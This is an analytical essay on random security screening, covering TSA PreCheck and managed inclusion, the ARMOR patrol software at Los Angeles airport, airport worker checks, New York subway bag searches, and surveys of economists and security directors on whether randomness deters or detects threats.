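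Random selection also requires staff to switch between quick and thorough checks. One person Kantor and Roberts interviewed said that a routine job requires falling into a pattern, and that it is easier to make mistakes if you have to keep switching. Another thought a less regular process kept staff more alert. Both could be right, depending on how often the task changes. European screeners already rotate between positions about every 20 minutes, but switching tasks from one visitor to the next is much more demanding. Venues can avoid this by giving the thorough checks to a separate team or by letting the machine change its own settings.

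Staff may also put less effort into a check when they have no reason to suspect the person, as officers at San Ysidro seem to have done with randomly selected vehicles. If a thorough search finds 80% of weapons when staff are suspicious but 60% when the person was picked at random, checking a random 30% of people stops 18% of attempts instead of 24%.

Kantor and Roberts report that front-line staff sometimes "bend the rule" when the selected person is obviously not a threat, and check the next person instead. The number of checks stays the same, so a manager who only counts them will not notice. Suppose the rule is to check a random 30% of visitors, four in five visitors look harmless, and staff pass over half of the harmless-looking people they should check. Visitors who look harmless then have about a 25% chance of being checked, compared with about 50% for everyone else. If staff pass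 over every harmless-looking person, an attacker who looks harmless is never checked.

Even when a device picks people at random, staff can wave the selected person through. A venue could check for this by having the device record each selection and comparing the record with the searches staff carried out. It could also send in testers who look harmless and count how often staff search them, to see whether the real screening rate matches the intended one.

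## Random checks in use at airports and in public transport

In an average week, TSA screens about 18 million air passengers, about 8 million of whom use PreCheck lanes, according to an opinion article on ArcaMax. PreCheck, which began at four airports in 2011, gives people TSA considers low-risk a faster and lighter check. Applicants pay a fee and give their fingerprints, and TSA checks their records. Members keep their shoes, belts and light jackets on and leave laptops and liquids in their bags. TSA has also randomly moved passengers from standard to PreCheck lanes and from PreCheck to standard lanes.

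### Sending passengers to the other lane

Random exclusion sends some passengers who qualify for PreCheck to the regular lane. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Risk-Based Security* (2015), a hearing record, describes how this worked for passengers who had not joined PreCheck but whom a computer rated as low-risk for a particular flight. TSA excluded them at different rates depending on their data, so some rarely got the fast lane and others usually did. According to TSA (2022), the agency still excluded a small percentage of eligible travellers to test whether PreCheck screening finds the people and objects that pose a threat. The customs service randomly rechecked cleared vehicles for much the same purpose.

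Under managed inclusion, which began in 2012, an officer at the checkpoint used a tablet to send a random share of ordinary passengers to the PreCheck lane for lighter screening. TSA excluded anyone it had already flagged as high-risk. Officers trained to spot suspicious behaviour watched the others, who were also supposed to pass an explosives-sniffing dog or be swabbed for traces of explosives. Local TSA directors could change the share of passengers sent to each lane.

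At the checkpoint, TSA randomly chose some passengers for its fast lanes, where the check was weaker, so an attacker could not know beforehand which lane he would get. TSA wanted to fill these lanes when few members turned up, and Congress had told it to make a quarter of passengers eligible for faster screening by the end of 2013. The share of passengers who got some form of faster screening rose from 9.6% in September 2013 to 50% in November 2014.

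In 2013 the TSA also asked manufacturers for devices that would send passengers to lanes at random. In *TSA Considering Implementing Randomized Security*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2013) welcomed the idea because a machine has no prejudices and nobody can game it. Some of his readers objected that a random lane makes no difference if every lane does the same check. Another reader pointed out that, even then, a smuggler who has bribed one screener can no longer be sure of reaching that screener.

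### What the model of PreCheck shows

In a 2016 study, Mark Stewart and John Mueller estimated how PreCheck affects the risk that a passenger brings down an airliner with a bomb. Schneier reprints the study's summary in *Security Analysis of TSA PreCheck*. Stewart and Mueller calculated that all security measures together, from intelligence work to resistance by passengers, reduce the risk by at least 98%. If half of passengers use PreCheck, the reduction grows by 0.056% for attacks by terrorist organisations and 0.021% for attacks by lone individuals. Under the worst assumptions, PreCheck lowers the reduction by about 0.1%.

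Random exclusion and managed inclusion had little effect on these results. If TSA sent 10% of non-PreCheck passengers to the fast lane, PreCheck would still reduce risk slightly, and TSA would save another $11 million a year. That is about 0.3% of the roughly $3.5 billion TSA's checkpoints cost in 2016. Skift, a travel news site, estimates that PreCheck saves $110 million a year.

A later paper, *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (Stewart and Mueller, 2018), helps explain why the effect is so small. Stewart and Mueller assume that the checkpoint stopped 25% of bombers before PreCheck. PreCheck lowers that rate to roughly 15% for passengers it treats as low-risk. It raises the rate to roughly 32.5% for high-risk passengers, because staff have more time for them. When half of all passengers use PreCheck, the overall rate rises to 30%.

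These figures imply that about 86% of bombers end up in the regular lane. If bombers were as likely as anyone else to get the fast lane, the checkpoint would stop only about 24% of them, slightly fewer than before PreCheck. The benefit therefore depends on TSA recognising who is low-risk. The table adds each random measure to these rates, assuming that it selects bombers at the same rate as everyone else.

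| Policy | Bomber in the regular lane | Bombers stopped at the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Same check for everyone, before PreCheck | always | 25% |
| PreCheck without random measures | 86% | 30% |
| PreCheck, with 10% of members sent to the regular lane | 87% | 30.3% |
| PreCheck, with 10% of other passengers sent to the fast lane | 77% | 28.5% |

Both measures follow the proportional rule. Excluding a random 10% of members gives 10% of the benefit of sending all of them to the regular lane, and that benefit is small because few bombers are members. Managed inclusion reduces detection by more than random exclusion improves it, since it offers the lighter check to the group with most of the bombers. The table leaves out the effect of the dogs. A bomber in the fast lane has about a 15% chance of being stopped, so a dog that independently finds 21% of bombs would raise that to the regular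 lane's 32.5%. If he meets a dog only half the time, the dog has to find 41%.

The overall effect looks even smaller because the checkpoint is only one of 18 obstacles in the model. The others include a 35% chance that the bomb is defective and a 50% chance that the aircraft survives the explosion. Together the obstacles defeat 93.1% of bombers who have not been deterred. They would still defeat 90.1% if the checkpoint stopped nobody, so a model like this cannot show that any change at the checkpoint matters much.

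Its inputs are also judgements, because Stewart and Mueller had little data on how often each measure works. They described each measure's chance of working in words such as "probably not" or "chances about even" and converted the words into percentages. Doubling or halving many of the rates barely changes the total, but this shows only that the total does not depend on any single guess.

A more important assumption is that TSA uses the time it saves on PreCheck members to check other passengers more closely. The University of Illinois' *Risk-based passenger screening could make air travel safer* describes simulations by Adrian Lee and Sheldon Jacobson in which checking everyone intensively made the system less secure, because it used resources on low-risk people. But if TSA cuts staff instead of reassigning them, the saved time does not go to other passengers. TSA's chief risk officer told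 Congress in 2015 that risk-based screening had saved $319 million in two years. TSA says it devotes more resources to regular lanes than to PreCheck lanes, but this does not show that it checks passengers in regular lanes more closely than before.

Attackers may also try to join PreCheck. RAND modelled this and found that it would reduce the security benefits of a trusted traveller programme but would not always eliminate them. Randomly excluding members from the fast lane is a hedge against this, because a member with a bomb might be sent to standard screening, but that is unlikely at an exclusion rate of a few per cent.

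### The audits of managed inclusion

TSA told auditors that managed inclusion gave more security than the standard check. GAO reported in December 2014 that TSA had tested each part separately, but never the whole process. TSA had planned to start testing the whole process in October 2014 but could not say where or how. GAO had already found that TSA could not show that officers reliably recognise dangerous passengers by their behaviour. The inspector general also reported that some airports used managed inclusion without all the dogs, swabs and observers.

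At the 2015 hearing the subcommittee's chairman, John Katko, said that TSA had cited managed inclusion's randomness as an advantage. He thought nobody had shown that the benefits of this unpredictability outweighed the risks, and wanted TSA to end the programme unless it fixed the problems. His objection applies to any random measure that weakens a check. An attacker who could be sent to either lane is worse off than one who is sure to get the fast lane, but better off than one who is sure to get the regular lane.

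In the best-known failure, which did not involve random selection, the computer gave PreCheck status to a former member of a domestic terrorist group who had been convicted of murder and explosives offences. An officer recognised the passenger, but the supervisor told the officer to let the passenger use the fast lane. The inspector general recommended that TSA limit PreCheck to people the government had vetted.

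Skift's *As PreCheck Hits Its Stride, TSA Dials Back on Randoms* reports that TSA began cutting back managed inclusion in spring 2015. That November, TSA stopped relying on swabs and limited the practice to airports with dogs. GAO reported in 2016 that these changes, together with stricter rules for the computer's ratings, had cut the number of people getting faster screening by 20%. Peter Neffenger, TSA's head at the time, says in Business Travel News' *TSA Administrator Peter Neffenger talks* that he ended managed inclusion and feared this would create long lines. The U.S. Travel Association's *Transforming Security at Airports* attributes the long queues of 2016 to this change, more passengers and fewer staff.

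Those queues were also a security risk, because a crowd in front of a checkpoint is a target. In 2016 attackers killed people in the public areas of the Brussels and Istanbul airports. The PreCheck model covers only bombs on aircraft.

TSA did not test the process as a whole until summer 2016, by then called Canine Expedited Screening. GAO accepted the design of the test in late 2017, but its public summary does not include the results. A whistleblower, formerly a local TSA director, complained that the agency used dogs to move unvetted passengers into PreCheck lanes for efficiency. According to HSToday's *OSC Informs Biden of PreCheck Concerns; TSA Responds*, the inspector general confirmed most of his allegations. In 2022 the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower complaints, told the president that TSA ran no covert tests of whether only vetted passengers got into those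 lanes. TSA replied that its technology checks every passenger's PreCheck status.

### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport randomized where they went rather than which passengers they checked. Starting in 2007, a program called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes) planned when and where they set up vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals the dog teams patrolled. The police had too few officers to cover every road and terminal at once, and an attacker could watch them for weeks before choosing a target.

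Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), some of whom helped to develop the method, explain it in *AI for Social Impact*. ARMOR treats each terminal as a target. Airport security experts estimated what an attacker would gain and the police would lose from an attack on each terminal, with and without a patrol there, based on how many people the attack could kill. The program then chooses the probability of patrolling each terminal by the same reasoning as the threat screening game, so busy terminals get more patrols but every terminal has some chance of being patrolled.

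The police used ARMOR for ten years, and seizures of guns and drugs at the airport rose significantly after they started using it. Perrault and colleagues say that evaluation was especially hard because security incidents are so rare. The rise in seizures is weak evidence of better detection, because the airport was not compared with a similar one without the software, and other changes there could have caused the rise. It is not evidence of deterrence, because seizures should have fallen if the patrols had frightened smugglers away.

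The US Coast Guard got a similar result from software for its harbour patrols. The patrols became less predictable, which it could measure directly. Without adding boats, it also reported more illegal activity in the port. This could mean that the patrols detected a larger share of the activity or that the activity itself increased.

A better test took place on the Los Angeles rail system, where fare dodgers are common enough to count. For 21 days in 2013, some patrols followed schedules from the software and others worked as usual. The patrols using the software caught significantly more people without tickets. The first version of the software had failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers, so the researchers wrote a new one that could change the plan during a shift. The test measured catches per patrol, not how many passengers paid, so it too provides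 little evidence about deterrence.

The same group designed software for the Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on some flights. TSA evaluated it and found it useful, and the service was still using it in 2020. Random scheduling makes it hard for an attacker to pick a flight without marshals, but the benefit may be small, judging by Stewart and Mueller's figures. They assume that marshals are on 20% of flights and would stop 5% of bombers on those flights, which is 1% of all attempts. If marshals stopped 30% of the bombers they met, all security measures together would defeat 93.4% of bombers instead of 93.1%. The calculation leaves out deterrence and the hijackings that marshals are mainly there to prevent.

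### Screening airport workers

Passengers go through a checkpoint every time they fly, but airport workers often enter secure areas with a badge and a code. In 2016 an airport employee in Somalia handed a laptop with a bomb in it to a passenger who had already cleared security. Whether to screen all workers or a random sample became an urgent question in the United States in December 2014, when prosecutors charged a baggage handler in Atlanta with helping to smuggle guns onto passenger flights to New York.

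In 2008 TSA compared the two methods in a trial at seven airports, some of which screened every worker while others screened workers at random. The evaluators judged that random screening was roughly as good at finding forbidden items and cost less. The following year GAO criticised the trial for weaknesses in its design, including the small number of airports. Counting the items found is also a poor way to compare the methods, because workers who expect a search leave forbidden things at home.

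After the Atlanta case, TSA asked the Aviation Security Advisory Committee, which represents airlines, airports, unions and other groups, to study the problem. In 2015 the committee advised against screening every worker, arguing that this would cost a great deal without making the whole system appreciably safer. It recommended more frequent random checks instead, so that all workers would expect that they could be searched at any time. Many of the committee's members would have had to pay for full screening or put up with it, so its advice calls for some caution. TSA's *ASAC Meeting Minutes* (2017) record that 24 of the committee's 28 recommendations on access control were complete two years later. TSA was also adding airports to a pilot of ATLAS (Advanced Threat and Local Allocation Strategy), part of its work on a risk model for screening employees.

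Random checks work best against workers who break the rules repeatedly. If staff check a random 10% of arrivals and find 90% of weapons, a worker who smuggles guns 20 times has an 85% chance of being caught at least once, while one who brings in a single bomb has a 9% chance. Random checks are therefore a reasonable answer to repeated smuggling like that in Atlanta, but a poor defence against a single attack unless a 9% risk of being caught would deter the worker.

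Inspectors making random checks can move around inside the airport and stop a worker anywhere, while a fixed checkpoint covers only its own door. But workers can avoid the checks if they see inspectors at one entrance and use another, or if they warn each other by phone, just as the drunk drivers in Rajasthan avoided theirs.

In 2023 TSA ordered airports to screen workers at random for weapons and explosives as they entered secure areas, and to buy the equipment for it. Airport operators sued, arguing that screening was TSA's job. In *City of Billings v. TSA* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the law allowed TSA to give airports this duty, but that the agency should have published the rule for public comment first. The judges did not have to decide whether screening a random sample of workers was enough.

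### The end of routine shoe removal

TSA required passengers to take their shoes off from 2006 (Michigan Public, *Shoes off at the airport?*, 2025) until 8 July 2025, when it ended the rule nationwide. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said that new technology and several layers of screening made the change possible. In its press release, *DHS to End 'Shoes-Off' Travel Policy* (TSA, 2025), the department also promised shorter waits. Fox News reported that some passengers may still face additional steps.

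The TSA's shoe check had stopped being universal long before the move to checking only a few passengers. Children under 13 and people over 74 had been exempt since around 2011. PreCheck members had kept their shoes on since 2013, according to Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025). If about 8 million of 18 million weekly passengers use PreCheck, the shoe check covered at most 56% of passengers. Anyone who could join PreCheck could avoid it.

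The change did not replace the universal check with a random one either. Passengers still go through a scanner with their shoes on, so the effect of the change depends on how often the scanner finds a threat in a shoe. The inspector general's classified tests, described earlier, raised doubts about how well it does this. Suppose the scanner finds 20% of bombs hidden in shoes and an X-ray of the shoes finds 80%. Ending the shoe check would then cut detection from 80% to 20% for passengers who used to take their shoes off. X-raying the shoes of a random 30% of them would raise it to 38%, recovering 30% of the lost benefit. If the scanner finds nearly everything, as Noem's argument implies, the shoe check was adding little and a random version would add even less.

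### Bag searches in the New York subway

The New York subway cannot screen everyone, because it has more than 400 stations and carries millions of riders a day, most of whom expect to reach a platform within a minute or two. In July 2005, after bombers attacked the London Underground, the New York police began searching the bags of some riders at some stations.

Police commanders varied the stations, times and number of checkpoints so that they would look random, but based their choices on passenger numbers, threats and available officers. At each checkpoint a sergeant set a selection rule, such as every fifth or every tenth person, based on how many riders and officers there were. This stopped officers from choosing people by appearance, but it made the selection predictable. Officers searched only bags large enough to hold a bomb, usually for a few seconds. A rider could refuse the search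 and leave the station. Police could not arrest riders just for refusing, but they could arrest a rider who came back in with the unsearched bag.

The New York Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of several riders, but a federal appeals court upheld the searches in *MacWade v. Kelly* (2006). American courts usually require some reason to suspect a person before a search, but make exceptions for programmes whose main purpose is not ordinary crime control. In those cases, judges weigh the importance of the purpose against the intrusion on privacy and consider whether the programme is reasonably effective.

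On that last question, the court relied on experts who testified for the city, including two senior police officials and Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on terrorism. They said that terrorists want their plans to succeed, so they look for predictable, weakly guarded targets and are deterred by uncertainty about where the police will be. The riders replied that the police had too few checkpoints to make a difference. The judges said it was not their job to decide how many checkpoints the city needed. They also did not require a measured effect, since deterrence by its nature leaves no data.

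The riders also objected that a bomber could refuse the search, walk out and use another station. The court answered that the searches would still be reasonably effective, because being turned away could disrupt a plan that depended on several bombs going off together, or force the bomber to set off his bomb in a less crowded place.

The right to refuse a search weakens deterrence. Suppose the police have checkpoints at 3% of entrances and stop one rider in ten there. A bomber then has a 0.3% chance of being stopped. If the police stop him, he can refuse and try another entrance, where the risk is the same. He loses only the time it takes to get there, so K, his loss from failure, is close to zero, and so is the chance of success below which he would give up. Someone who understood these odds would not be deterred, whatever share of riders the police stopped at each checkpoint.

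The policy can therefore deter only people who overestimate the risk, dislike uncertainty or have a plan that a short delay would ruin. The evidence for the first two groups comes mostly from ordinary people, such as the drivers in the Rajasthan and American studies. The third group includes people planning a coordinated attack like the London one, where four men carried bombs at the same time. But if each bomber had a 0.3% chance of being stopped, the police would stop at least one of the four only about 1.2% of the time.

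The court ruled that the police had a reasonable basis for the programme. It did not find that the searches had prevented an attack, and did not compare them with anything else the officers could have done.

### Why attack counts cannot settle the question

Attacks are far too rare to measure the effect of random checks by counting attacks before and after a checkpoint starts using them. Stewart and Mueller note that nobody had tried to bomb an airliner from inside the United States for several decades. They estimate that since 2001 a passenger's chance of dying in a terrorist attack on any one flight, anywhere in the world, has been one in 110 million.

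Suppose a subway system would face one bombing attempt every 20 years on average, and random searches cut that rate in half. Twenty years without an attempt would be only 1.6 times as likely with the searches (61%) as without them (37%), so it would be weak evidence that they worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 46 attempts before the searches began and 23 after, which would take about 900 years in each period.

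The share of American passengers who got PreCheck's lighter check rose fivefold in 14 months, then fell by a fifth after criticism from the inspector general. No bomber tried to get through in either period, which is equally consistent with the lighter check being just as safe as the standard one and with it being much weaker but untested.

Even a long record of attempted attacks would be hard to interpret, because it includes only the attempts that someone noticed. It leaves out attackers who gave up after seeing the checkpoint, and those who chose a shopping centre instead are recorded elsewhere. Governments also tend to add checks after an attack, when the number of attempts may be about to fall anyway.

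Guns are found at airport checkpoints often enough to study. *Using Risk-Based Security to Quantify the Number of Firearms Missed* estimates how many guns get through, using public figures on guns found, passengers screened and the share of passengers in PreCheck lanes. Such estimates can show whether one kind of lane misses more guns than another. But they reveal little about deterrence, because no screening rate deters people who have forgotten that they packed a gun.

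## What economists and security staff say about random checks

Attacks are too rare to show whether random checks work, so judges and regulators often rely on expert opinion, as the court did when it upheld the New York bag searches. Economists, stadium security directors and European airport officials have given their views on random checks, but few had measurements to base them on.

### The Chicago poll

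A former head of TSA argued that airports should put each passenger through only some of the possible extra procedures, such as a pat-down, bag search or swab, chosen at random. He said this would make it "much harder for terrorists to learn how to evade security procedures". In 2012 the University of Chicago's business school asked a panel of economists whether he was right. The Kent Clark Center's *Security Screening* reproduces their comments.

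*Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) describes the panel as drawn equally from seven top economics departments. Each week its members say how far they agree with a statement, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The TSA statement came four questions before one that Gordon and Dahl date to 23 May 2012, so the panel probably voted on it in late April.

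The panel's median vote was "uncertain", with a median confidence of 5, according to the Kent Clark Center's *Richard Thaler*, which lists the behavioural economist's votes beside the panel's. At most half of those who voted therefore agreed. Thaler strongly agreed, with a confidence of 8.

Several panellists doubted they had anything useful to say. Judith Chevalier was not sure it was an economics question, and Robert Hall wanted anti-terrorist policy to be "evidence-based, not Aristotelian". Nancy Stokey asked whether there was any theory or evidence, although Martonosi and Barnett had published their model six years earlier. Edward Lazear, whose paper on speeding and terrorism compares announced checks with random ones, said he would need to research the issue more thoroughly.

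Gordon and Dahl found that panellists answer "uncertain" much less often when a question has a large academic literature. The median vote on the TSA statement therefore probably reflects a lack of research, and it is weak evidence against random checks.

### Random instead of what?

Thaler wrote that "of course" a mixed strategy is better. Jonathan Levin thought the idea fitted many studies in which random audits catch or deter bad behaviour. Angus Deaton asked why searching fewer people should be safer if each search is equally intense. Both sides can be right, because the value of random checks depends on what they replace.

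Suppose an attacker can carry a gun under his clothes, a knife in his bag or a bomb. A pat-down finds 90% of guns, a bag search finds 90% of knives and a swab finds 90% of bombs, but each check finds only that kind of weapon. The table shows how often staff stop him.

| What each passenger gets | Attacker who picks a weapon blindly | Attacker who knows the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Always the pat-down | 30% | 0% |
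| One of the three, drawn at random | 30% | 30% |
| All three | 90% | 90% |

If staff have time for only one procedure per passenger, Thaler is right, because choosing it at random stops 30% of attackers who know the plan, while a fixed choice stops none. If staff have time for all three, Deaton is right, because using only one lets through 70% of attackers instead of 10%. The former TSA head's claim is harder to defend, since he offered random procedures as an alternative to putting everyone through "the full gamut".

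In this example, random selection does not even make it harder to find a sure way through, because any trick that beats all three procedures also beats whichever one is drawn. James Stock pointed to an exception, an airport that keeps its methods secret and rarely uses them. If staff use a procedure on 2% of passengers, a group that makes 20 test runs has only a 33% chance of encountering it. But a procedure that rare stops at most 2% of attackers. Claudia Goldin said random procedures would probably be harder to learn but easier to get through.

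Pinelopi Goldberg asked why terrorists would not send several people on a flight, since some would get through by chance. Staff who check 30% of people at random will rarely stop every member of a group, as the calculation with two attackers showed, but that is true of any check that stops few people, random or not.

Goldberg also thought profiling more effective than randomisation. Caroline Hoxby wanted to combine the two by making the chance of random selection depend on a person's characteristics, with enormous penalties for carrying dangerous items. Her proposal is close to the threat screening games, where the chance of a thorough check depends on the passenger's risk level. Heavy penalties make failure worse for the attacker and so raise the deterrence threshold, but only for attackers who care about being punished. Kenneth Judd thought random procedures would not stop people as intelligent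 and suicidal as the September 11 hijackers. Austan Goolsbee supported the idea as long as terrorists are not too "nuts" to be deterred.

David Autor favoured giving officers discretion and doubted that randomising some procedures would stop terrorists from learning. David Cutler thought theory was unclear on whether rules or discretion work better. Neither mentioned that staff who choose for themselves tend to fall into patterns.

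### What security directors want from randomness

The Rutgers team asked people who run venue security what random checks are for, and Kantor and Roberts report how often these experts mentioned each of four goals.

| Goal | Who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Deceiving or confusing an adversary | Almost all the experts |
| Monitoring how well security works | Some security experts |
| Keeping staff capable and alert | Few security experts |
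| Reaching a level of security between two fixed options | Engineers, and few people who run security |

To explain why checks should be unpredictable, one expert described a sniffer dog that checks a bin and sometimes comes back later, so someone watching through binoculars cannot tell when it is safe to put a bomb in the bin. Another wanted to avoid the fixed schedule of the camp guards in the television comedy *Hogan's Heroes*, which guaranteed prisoners about 19 minutes of safety.

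The last goal is the reason for checking some people more thoroughly when a venue cannot afford to do so for everyone, and the 30% claim is about this kind of gain. Most directors support random checks because they expect a deterrent effect, for which the claim includes no figure. Fewer know about the gain in detection, which they could calculate from their own test results.

The team also found seven meanings of "random" in use and put five of them in its survey.

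| Method | What decides | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Check every nth person | A count | An observer can count too |
| Use a device that visitors see, such as a mat | Chance | None of the experts had used one |
| Use a hidden device in the metal detector | Chance | Staff may still wave people through |
| Decide on the day whether to use a measure, such as extra dogs | Usually threat information, the crowd or available staff | The decision can become routine |
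| Draw one of several prepared plans before a shift | Chance | Staff must be able to carry out every plan |

Only three of the five rely on chance. The team left out the other two, in which security personnel or individual employees decided on the spot.

Some directors used "random" even more loosely. One said his venue's main random method was monitors that raise an alarm when they detect chemical, biological or radiological material. Another gave the example of scanning credentials on the field, which let staff check anyone who looked out of place. Neither method involves chance, so a director who reports good results from "random" checks may be describing checks that are not random.

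### Important, feasible and rarely used

One of the 25 or so practices in the survey was a second, random check of some bags at a normal bag-check table, using an X-ray machine, a liquid scanner, an explosives test or a dog. More than half of the directors rated this important, and majorities also thought it feasible and sustainable, but only 17% had ever done it. So at least two thirds of those who rated it important had never tried it.

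Kantor and Roberts do not give the number of directors who answered, and 17% could be one person in six or four in 24. They surveyed selected leaders in the field, so the percentages may not represent venues in general. They suggest calling a highly rated practice a "best practice" until field evidence allows a more objective assessment. That gives a lot of weight to ratings from directors who had just read that random checks work.

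Randomly varying metal detector settings was the least used practice, and only one respondent had tried it. Others said they did not see the benefit, that it might raise liability issues, or that they already changed settings according to risk. One was not sure he would prefer "randomizing to screening all". In Kantor and Roberts's stadium example, everyone is still screened, and the quicker setting meets the league's standard. The survey question left out these details, so some directors may have rejected a weaker scheme than the one the researchers had in mind.

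Liability is a serious concern for directors and may lead them to reject a random check that would make visitors safer. If an attacker gets in after a random draw has passed him over, lawyers will ask why nobody searched him. Without the extra check, he would have been at least as likely to get in, but there would be no draw to blame. Kantor and Roberts suggest giving managers a chart that shows the mix of settings detecting more than the required minimum and keeping the queue within its limit.

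Directors also worried about their staff. One thought it dangerous to let the same guard be random in his duties, because it would make him less efficient. Another said that front-line staff must treat cases as clear-cut and leave ambiguous ones to supervisors. One director had seen staff profile people unintentionally when picking every nth person. These are reasons against letting guards choose whom to check, but much weaker reasons against selection by machine, which two directors suggested.

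Regulation adds a cost because the US government certifies screening devices through expensive tests, and each new combination of settings would look like a new algorithm needing its own test. Engineers told the team that laboratories could store the sensor data from one test and run new algorithms on it, without moving the bags through again. Manufacturers are reluctant to reveal the data because competitors could then copy the sensors or sell rival software for them.

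### What European airports do

Zeballos and colleagues asked similar questions at European airports. They contacted 22 experts through their own institutions' networks, and eight agreed to take part: a regulator, a police officer, a security manager at a large airport and five people working at small airports in a second country. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and the researchers then visited all but one of the airports to see the measures. The experts could ask for sensitive statements to be deleted.

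The experts gave 48 reasons for using unpredictable measures. The most common, with nine mentions, was that regulations require them. Eight were about closing gaps in security, for example by swabbing random passengers and staff at a small airport that has no explosives dogs. Six were about deterrence and five about confusing an opponent. Others were that staff might become more aware of threats or practise procedures they seldom use.

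The researchers collected ten measures:

- **Around the airport:** irregular patrols, surprise badge checks, unannounced checks that staff are following the rules, moving staff between posts without warning, and checks on a quota of goods from unknown suppliers.
- **At the security checkpoint:** explosives swabs for a quota of passengers or bags, assigning passengers to lanes, and extra checks at the discretion of staff.
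- **At the gate or abroad:** matching passengers' identity documents to their boarding passes on randomly selected flights, and extra checks that an airline orders at foreign airports whose security it does not trust.

Only three of these apply to passengers at the checkpoint, and they differ in how random they are. An algorithm picks who is swabbed. Lane assignment depends on each lane's capacity, and officers may choose people for extra checks based on suspicious behavior.

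The experts described three ways to use unpredictability. Airports can vary when or where an existing check takes place, for example by changing a patrol's route, which needs no extra staff. They can also add checks to the regular ones, which requires more staff. The third option is to replace regular checks, but no airport had done this yet. Zeballos and colleagues warn that reducing regular checks could weaken security and that passengers might feel less safe.

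The airports usually did not evaluate these measures systematically. One had assessed lane assignment for operational efficiency and another had assessed how much its patrols varied, but neither assessed how many threats the measure found or how many people it deterred. Airports can therefore show that they comply with the rules on unpredictability without knowing whether the measures work.

Some of the measures cannot deter in the usual way because the people they target do not see them. Zeballos and colleagues include lane assignment and the switching of workplaces in this group. They suggest that very frequent checks might lose their effect as people get used to them and very rare ones might go unnoticed, but they had no data on the best frequency.

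The experts made a stronger case for using randomness against insiders. Some airports send X-ray images to screeners in a remote room, and software can choose at random who sees each one. If a smuggler has bribed one of 20 screeners, his bag has only a 5% chance of reaching that screener. Random assignment doesn't reduce coverage, because staff still check every bag.

### What experience can show

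In *Towards unpredictability in airport security*, Ghelfi-Waechter and Bearth surveyed airport employees online over time after an unannounced security check and compared them with a control group. Employees reported a deterrent effect that lasted at least a month. If it lasted only a month, an employee checked once a year would feel it about 8% of the time. The researchers note that they don't know how the checks affect employees' behaviour or how much they detect.

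This research comes from a small group of researchers. Ghelfi-Waechter leads research at the Zurich airport police, who carry out security checks at the airport. She also worked on the European interviews and one of the Zurich smuggling experiments, and Bearth worked on several of those experiments. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than agreement between independent groups would be.

Security staff are reliable witnesses to what happens at their own checkpoints. The director who said that a supervisor chose supposedly random lanes in order had seen it happen, and had no reason to make his own operation look bad. Staff can also measure detection by sending in testers, as some Rutgers respondents did. One hired college-aged workers, told them to be creative, and had a different person try a different tactic on any return to the same spot. But even a director with long experience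 who sees no attacks cannot tell whether the checks deterred anyone or nobody was planning an attack.

Directors who have tried the random second bag check could provide better evidence than a rating. If staff X-ray a random 500 of the bags they have already searched by hand and find ten forbidden items, the hand search is missing about two items in every 100 bags. At that rate, in a crowd with 20,000 bags, X-raying a random 30% after the hand search would find about 120 items, and X-raying all of them would find about 400. If the rate fell over a season, visitors might be leaving forbidden items at home, or the hand searches might have improved. Testers carrying hidden items could help the venue find out which.
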